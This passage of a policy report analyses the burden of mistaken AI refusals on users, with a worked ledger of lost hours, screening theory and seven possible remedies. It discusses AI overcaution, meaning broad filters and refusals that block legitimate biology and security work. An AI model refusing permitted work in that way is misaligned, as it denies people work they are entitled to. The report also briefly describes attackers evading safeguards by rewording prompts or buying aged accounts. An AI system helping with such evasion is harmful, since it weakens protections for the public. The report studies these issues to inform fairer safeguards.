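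Following up with people later is riskier. An email about a refused conversation on suicide could arrive in an inbox that the user shares with a partner. The company should ask permission in advance, inside the product, and leave the topic out of any later message. Some people will say no. Those who most fear surveillance may also be the most upset by a refusal, so the survey will probably understate the psychological cost.

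Deciding which refusals were mistaken requires reading the requests. Trained reviewers could read a random sample with names removed, but they would not always agree. Suppose a company refuses 60,000 requests and two reviewers read the same 1,000 of them. They agree that 780 should have received an answer, agree that 120 should not have, and disagree about 100. The company should report a range of 46,800 to 52,800 mistaken refusals, before allowing for sampling error.

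Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, because an honest chemist and a poisoner can send the same words. Reviewers also need clear instructions about the safety margin. If they check only whether the classifier followed its rules, they will mark every deliberate block of a harmless request as correct, and the count may miss the largest source of mistaken refusals. Even whether a reply is a refusal, which is easier to judge, is sometimes unclear. Jordan had one person label 100 replies by hand, and where the two AI judges agreed, the person agreed with them 91% of the time.

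### A ledger of 50,000 refusals

A hypothetical example shows what these measures would add to a refusal rate. Suppose a company mistakenly refuses 50,000 requests in a month. Skilled users send 80% of all legitimate requests and less skilled users send the rest, and the filter refuses both groups at the same rate. After a refusal, 5% of the skilled users give up and the others spend 2 minutes getting an answer. Thirty percent of the less skilled users give up and the others spend 8 minutes.

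| | Skilled users | Less skilled users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken refusals | 40,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Abandoned tasks | 2,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Tasks completed after a refusal | 38,000 | 7,000 | 45,000 |
| Minutes spent on each | 2 | 8 | |
| Hours spent | 1,267 | 933 | 2,200 |

Here, the less skilled fifth of users accounts for 42% of the hours lost and 60% of the abandoned tasks. A benchmark of refusal rates would not show this inequality, although other tests have found gaps in refusal rates between groups.

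The hours include only people who persisted, as burden hours do under the Paperwork Reduction Act. If everyone who gave up had first tried for 5 minutes, the total would rise by 417 hours and the less skilled users' share would rise to 45%. Leaving out the people who give up can also make a worse service look better. If the company replaced its refusal message with a more confusing one, half of the less skilled users might give up instead of 30%. The total would then fall from 2,200 hours to 1,933, an apparent improvement of 12%, while the number of abandoned tasks would rise from 5,000 to 7,000. Any estimate therefore has to report both the hours and the number of abandoned tasks.

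Converting the hours into money introduces another distortion. American agencies usually value people's time at a wage. If the skilled users in the ledger earn $40 an hour and the less skilled $15, the less skilled users' share falls from 42% of the hours to 22% of the dollar cost because they earn less. A company that needs a dollar figure, for example to decide whether its friction is worthwhile, should value everyone's time at the same rate or at least publish the hours as well.

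The choice of measure can determine which improvement a company makes. Suppose it can fund only one of two projects. Better training data would cut mistaken refusals by a fifth for all users, leaving 1,760 hours and 4,000 abandoned tasks. A clearer refusal message would not help skilled users, but it would halve the time less skilled users spend and the share of them who give up, leaving 1,833 hours and 3,500 abandoned tasks. A manager with a target for refusal rates or hours would choose the training data, and one with a target for abandoned tasks would choose the message.

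## Ways to move the cost away from those least able to pay

A developer that finds that its less skilled users lose the most time can reduce the total burden by narrowing its classifiers or giving more partial help. Other remedies leave the classifiers unchanged and shift the burden from the refused user to someone else, such as the developer or an institution. Where a hurdle remains, economic theory offers some guidance on what form it should take, and benefit programmes provide evidence on how to make it easier to clear.

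### Tolls and damages

Tokarski (2025, revised 2026), in *Screening with Tolls and Damages*, divides hurdles into tolls and damages. A toll, such as a fee, a queue or a form, takes money or effort but leaves the service intact. A damage makes the service worse, through lower quality, delay or limits on use, so it hurts people more the more they value the service. Queuing early for a clinic appointment is about as unpleasant whatever the appointment is for, but a month on a waiting list is much worse for someone with an untreated injury than for someone due a check-up.

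If a person values the full service at $v$, they get $xv - c$ from it, where $x$ is its quality (1 if undamaged) and $c$ is the toll. Suppose that everyone has an alternative worth 2, and that the provider can serve only people who value its service at 4 or more. It could charge a toll of 2 or damage the service by halving its quality. Either way, someone who values the service at 4 gets 2, the same as from the alternative, so both options exclude the same people. But someone who values it at 10 gets 8 with the toll and only 5 with the damage. Tokarski proves that when there is one scarce good, any scheme that uses damage can be replaced by one that uses only tolls and leaves nobody worse off.

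With two scarce goods, damages such as longer waits can be worthwhile. Suppose one housing estate is more popular than another, and applicants differ mainly in how badly they need a home. A toll high enough to ration the popular estate may use up most of what people gain by living there. The designer could add an option for that estate with a lower toll and a longer wait. If the people who choose it mostly wanted the popular estate anyway, they benefit and few others switch. Tolls alone are likely to be better when people prefer whichever option is nearest, as with appointments at offices around a city.

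A fallback to a weaker model resembles a damage, because a chemist whose work depends on the strongest model loses more from it than a curious amateur does. A verification form is more like a toll, since it might take either of them an afternoon. Tokarski's first result therefore seems to favour forms. But most forms also involve a wait, and Tokarski counts delay as a damage. He classes prior authorisation, where a patient needs approval before treatment, as a damage too. Similarly, a two-week review does the most harm to a security tester with an urgent job.

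The analogy fails because the hurdles have different purposes. Tokarski's designer wants scarce appointments or homes to go to the people who value them most, while an AI developer wants to prevent harm. A thief who expects to make $5,000 will readily put $20 worth of effort into a form. If falling back to a weaker model would cut the expected takings to $500, the fallback protects victims far more than the form does. Lowering quality is an inefficient way to ration appointments because it falls hardest on whoever needs the best service, but that same property can make it useful against misuse. A form can also reveal who the applicant is, unlike Tokarski's tolls. His results therefore don't show that developers should replace fallbacks with verification.

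Tokarski's extension to people who find the same toll unequally hard is more useful here. If a person values access at $v$ and $r$ measures how hard they find each unit of the toll, the largest toll they will accept is $v/r$. Suppose access is worth $300 to two researchers, but paperwork is three times as hard for one of them. She will behave like someone who values access at $100. Tokarski finds that a damaged option with a lower toll becomes more attractive when people avoid the toll because it is hard for them, and less attractive when they avoid it because they don't much want the service. This is a reason for developers to keep a fallback that requires no paperwork alongside any verification programme. Tokarski suggests that administrative hurdles may often be the second case, because people in great need may finish the form despite finding it hard. But the closing of Social Security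 offices deterred many people who would have qualified, which suggests that people in great need often don't finish.

Yang's *Screening Frontiers* (2026) gives two conditions under which a government that can also use taxes gains nothing from an ordeal. The first is that the ordeal is easier for more capable people, whom the government wants to keep from claiming. The second is that the ordeal makes take-up less responsive to a small tax cut, so it wastes effort without improving the sorting. Rewording a blocked prompt seems to meet the first condition, since practised attackers are probably better at it than beginners.

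### A direct route and an optional one

Hiring presents a similar problem. An employer can see an applicant's qualifications and work history but has to infer other abilities from a "report", such as a cover letter or a take-home assignment. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, assume that raising a report from an applicant's true level $x$ to a higher level $r$ costs

$$c\!\left(\frac{r-x}{\theta}\right),$$

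where $c$ rises with the size of the exaggeration and $\theta$ is the applicant's skill at polishing. A good report can therefore come from real ability or from a talent for writing reports.

If AI improved everyone's polishing by the same amount, the employer could raise its standard. But when some applicants gain much more than others, a good report mostly identifies the people who are best with the tools. Qian and Yu prove that as these differences grow, the best possible rule approaches ignoring reports and hiring on the visible record alone.

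Before that limit, reports still have some value, and a simple "dual-track" rule captures nearly all of it. The employer hires people with strong records directly, without asking for a report. Some of those who would otherwise miss out may submit one, and the employer raises the direct cutoff slightly to make room for those who pass. The bar on this second route is so high that an applicant needs both real ability and nearly the best polishing skill in their group. In one worked example, the total value of the hires, after subtracting applicants' costs, is approximately

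$$\frac{11}{8} + \frac{5}{512\,s}$$

when $s$, the spread in polishing skill, is large. At $s = 10$, the optional route adds less than 0.1%.

An AI developer could use the same design for verification, approving clear cases immediately from public records and letting everyone else choose whether to describe their work. Anthropic's rules for security firms already do something similar by letting a firm with one public proof of expertise skip much of the paperwork. Approving clear cases this way would also give reviewers more time for difficult applications.

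The optional route would do less for the people this report is most concerned about, because it admits the excluded applicants who present themselves best. Two of the model's assumptions also fit poorly here. Qian and Yu assume that, among people with the same record, polishing skill is unrelated to ability. But a practised fraudster may write a more convincing application than an honest beginner, which would make polish a mild warning sign. And in the model a bad hire loses the employer some productivity, whereas approving an attacker could do enormous harm to people who had no part in the decision.

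Qian and Yu also explain why an employer might keep a useless form. If it cares only about whom it hires, it has no reason to drop a requirement that no longer affects the outcome, because applicants do the work. In their most extreme example, applicants spend effort worth almost as much as the job, and the employer hires the same people it would have hired without the requirement. A company running a verification programme could check whether its written statement is useful by counting how many decisions it changed.

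### Applicants with AI to help them

AI can also help people with the forms themselves. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, match its abilities to the three costs of administrative burden. It reduces learning costs by explaining rules in plain language, compliance costs by drafting and filling in documents, and psychological costs by dealing with rejections and chasing up replies.

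When applications become easier, more people apply. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) models a person with a legal problem who can hire a lawyer, represent themselves or give up. Suppose representing oneself takes $1,000 worth of drafting and succeeds 30% of the time, while a lawyer charges $5,000 and succeeds 60% of the time. Self-representation is the best choice for claims worth between about $3,300 and $13,300. If AI cuts the drafting effort by 80%, that range widens to about $670 to $16,000. Some of the new filings come from people who would otherwise have hired a lawyer, and others from people who would have given up.

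Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions where AI may have strained a public service in this way. Some German social courts saw 55% more cases in 2025 and largely blamed AI-written claims. Some submissions ran to over 4,000 pages. The researchers included a case only if officials or another reputable source had attributed the surge to AI, so the collection doesn't measure how much AI contributed.

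In 14 of the cases, the government responded by adding friction. Fees and in-person appointments are quick to introduce, but they mostly deter poorer and less digitally skilled people, who may be the ones AI had just helped to apply. Schmitz and colleagues recommend building digital identity into the most exposed services instead. This lets a government limit the number of requests per person and fill in details it already holds, so honest applicants have less to do. But it takes much longer to set up, and people without documents still need another way to apply.

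Developers of AI systems face the same choice, since an applicant to Anthropic's verification programme can ask Claude to draft the application. Written statements will become weaker evidence, while third-party records, such as a company register, will remain as strong. That helps established firms unless developers also find ways to recognise people without such records.

### Seven remedies compared

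The table ranks seven remedies by how much evidence there is that they would relieve the users now most burdened by mistaken refusals. None of the evidence comes from an experiment on AI refusals.

| Remedy | Who pays | What happens to harmful users | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with applying, or automatic approval | Developer | They face the same checks with less paperwork | Strong for benefit programmes |
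| No charge for refused requests | Developer | They can test the filters more cheaply | In use, but no published results |
| Staffed review of disputed blocks | Developer | They can appeal too, but a person examines the request | One study of court cases |
| Vouching by an institution | Institution | They must join or deceive it | Proposals only |
| Published refusal figures by type of user | Developer | They may learn where filters are weak | No direct test |
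| Provisional access with later audit | Possible victims | They can act before the audit | None, and a warning from Medicaid |
| Lighter limits for accounts with a good record | Newcomers | They can build up or buy a record | Theory predicts that newcomers lose out |

The best evidence on automatic approval comes from health insurance in Massachusetts. Until 2009, the state chose a plan for people on low incomes who had applied and qualified for free cover but not chosen one themselves. From 2010, it left them uninsured until they chose. In *Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets?*, Shepard and Wagner (2022) compared the poorest group with people on somewhat higher incomes, who had never been enrolled automatically. They found that having to choose a plan reduced enrolment by 33%. In an earlier version, *Reducing Ordeals through Automatic Enrollment*, they calculated that raising premiums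 by $470, or 57%, would have had the same effect. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, an extra $1 million of public money covers 55% to 66% more people through automatic enrolment than through larger premium subsidies.

The people who dropped out were younger, healthier and poorer than those who stayed. Ordeals are usually defended on the grounds that they exclude the people who value the benefit least, but Shepard and Wagner point out that healthy people are also cheap to insure, so excluding them saves little. Something similar may be true of verification for AI. A patient who has one question about a virus and doesn't find verification worth the trouble also poses almost no risk, so excluding them makes nobody much safer.

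Personal help also raises take-up, as Finkelstein and Notowidigdo found in their Pennsylvania food aid experiment. *Toolkit Evidence on Interventions to Increase Take Up*, a guide by What Works Growth, puts the cost per enrolled person at $20 for a letter alone and $60 for a letter plus help. If those figures refer to the additional people enrolled, each person the help added beyond the letter cost about $89. The help tended to reach people less needy than existing recipients, so a developer offering such help would have to check who was using it.

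A developer could send a mostly completed form to anyone publicly credited with reporting a software flaw, inviting them to confirm only their identity. Less paperwork would attract some attackers who could always have passed the checks but hadn't bothered. Self-taught researchers with no public credits would not be invited and would still need a person to help them.

### What the developer could pay for

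Under Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* policy of June 2026, developers paid nothing for a request that Fable 5 refused before producing any output, and the request didn't count towards their usage limits. Anthropic later began charging for these refusals when the request involves biology, frontier AI development or an attempt to extract a model's reasoning, but they are still free for cybersecurity. All refusals now count towards the limits. If the request then goes to a fallback model, the customer also pays for that model's answer, though Anthropic's *Fallback credit* usually covers the extra cost of loading the conversation into a second model.

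Anthropic says it charges for refusals to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards. That is a reasonable aim, because an attacker could otherwise test thousands of wordings without paying for the failed ones. But charging won't deter criminals who use a stolen account, and it adds a financial cost for legitimate biologists whose requests are refused.

Anthropic's reason for choosing these subjects is also unclear. The developer page says they have "low volumes of false positives", while Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* says their false positive rates are the lowest. A subject can have few false positives and still have a high false positive rate. Suppose a filter wrongly refuses 1% of a million harmless programming requests and 40% of 5,000 harmless requests from professional biologists. That is 10,000 false positives in programming and only 2,000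 in biology, but a biologist's request is 40 times as likely to be wrongly refused. Anthropic publishes neither the volumes nor the rates. Because the biology filters are deliberately broad, some of these customers may be paying for blocks that Anthropic expected.

A free monthly allowance would be fairer. If the first 50 refusals each month cost nothing, most honest users would never pay for one, while somebody testing thousands of wordings on one account soon would. The developer would bear a small cost, which would give it slightly more reason to fix its mistakes. The allowance would save users money but not time, and time is probably the larger loss for most of them.

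Having staff review appeals could give users an answer about their refused requests. People who use Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's apps can report a mistaken block with a feedback button. Anthropic says these reports help it improve the safeguards, but it doesn't promise a decision on the individual request. If a company refused 60,000 requests a month, users appealed 10% of them and each review took five minutes, the work would take 500 hours a month, or about three full-time staff.

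AI could make these reviews faster. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for people who check the paperwork when a court is asked to rule against someone who never responded to a claim. Reviewers worked faster and more accurately with it. They caught most of its mistakes but sometimes relied on it too much. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that AI could also replace standard denial letters with individual explanations of what evidence an appeal would need.

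Appeals favour people who know how to appeal. A company can partly correct for this by applying each successful appeal to similar requests from users who didn't complain. Harmful users can also appeal, but a person will review their request, and repeated appeals would draw attention to the account.

Publishing refusal figures by type of user would take up some of the developer's staff time and might embarrass it. Outsiders could then check claims such as Anthropic's about false positives. Attackers would learn very little from figures for broad groups, such as nurses or security staff, but they could use figures for narrow topics to find weak spots. Nobody has tested whether publication leads companies to refuse fairly, and the total amount of paperwork in America has kept growing even though estimates of it are published. The figures would still be needed to find out whether any of the other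 remedies worked.

### Relying on other people's trust

An organisation can vouch that a user's work is legitimate, which spares the user from proving it alone. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes a strict version of vouching for hazardous biological data. Researchers and their institutions would sign an agreement limiting the data to approved projects. The researchers would then run their programs on a secure system that monitored use and released only results that had passed a risk check.

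Universities could vouch for people seeking AI access, unions for freelance members, and open-source projects for contributors, including those who work under a pseudonym. Vouching takes staff time and puts the organisation's reputation at risk. If one contributor's misuse could lose the whole project its access, the project will vouch only for people it knows well. That protects the public but favours insiders and does not help beginners who have no contacts.

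Any easier route will also let in some attackers. In the earlier verification example, 1,980 legitimate tasks worth $5 each remained blocked. Suppose vouching unblocks half of them at a cost of $1 each, for a net gain of $3,960. If it also lets through one more harmful attempt, it is still worthwhile if that attempt does less than $3,960 of damage. If it lets through five, they must average less than $792 each. Vouching therefore makes sense for routine security work, but vouching alone is not enough for anything that could contribute to a biological weapon.

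With provisional access, the developer lifts some restrictions immediately and checks the user's documents or activity later. This would particularly help someone responding to an attack, who can't wait for a review. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that access to more capable systems should come with an identifiable user, a record of use and a way to intervene after misuse. Intervening later is enough if the damage is small or reversible, but otherwise victims suffer serious and permanent harm because the developer didn't check first.

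A developer could reduce this risk by granting access to only one subject at a time. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a way to train a model so that the developer can add or remove knowledge of a field such as virology or cybersecurity. A person on provisional access for security work would then get no extra help with viruses. The method has so far been tried on a model with 800 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

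The later check can itself become a burden. ideas42's *The Hidden Cost of Friction* describes how Arkansas removed 17,000 adults from Medicaid in the first year of its work requirement. About 95% of them were working or exempt but had struggled with the reporting. An audit of AI users should therefore rely on records the developer already has, and require documents only when something looks wrong.

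Lighter limits for accounts with a good record are the least well supported remedy, although they seem fair and require no paperwork. They don't help someone whose first serious request is blocked. An attacker who plans ahead can earn the lighter limits by asking harmless questions for a few months, or can buy an established account. Qian and Yu cite research by Ashlagi and colleagues on a closely related problem in hiring: as AI makes applications less informative, employers give more weight to experience and turn away newcomers who would have done well.

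Ashlagi and colleagues found that a fairly cheap extra assessment can restore those newcomers' chances. An AI developer could offer new users a short practical test, but the test would measure their skill at security work, and a capable attacker would pass it. Newcomers need a way to show they are honest, such as a conversation with a reviewer or a first project under closer monitoring. Nobody has yet tested how well either would work.
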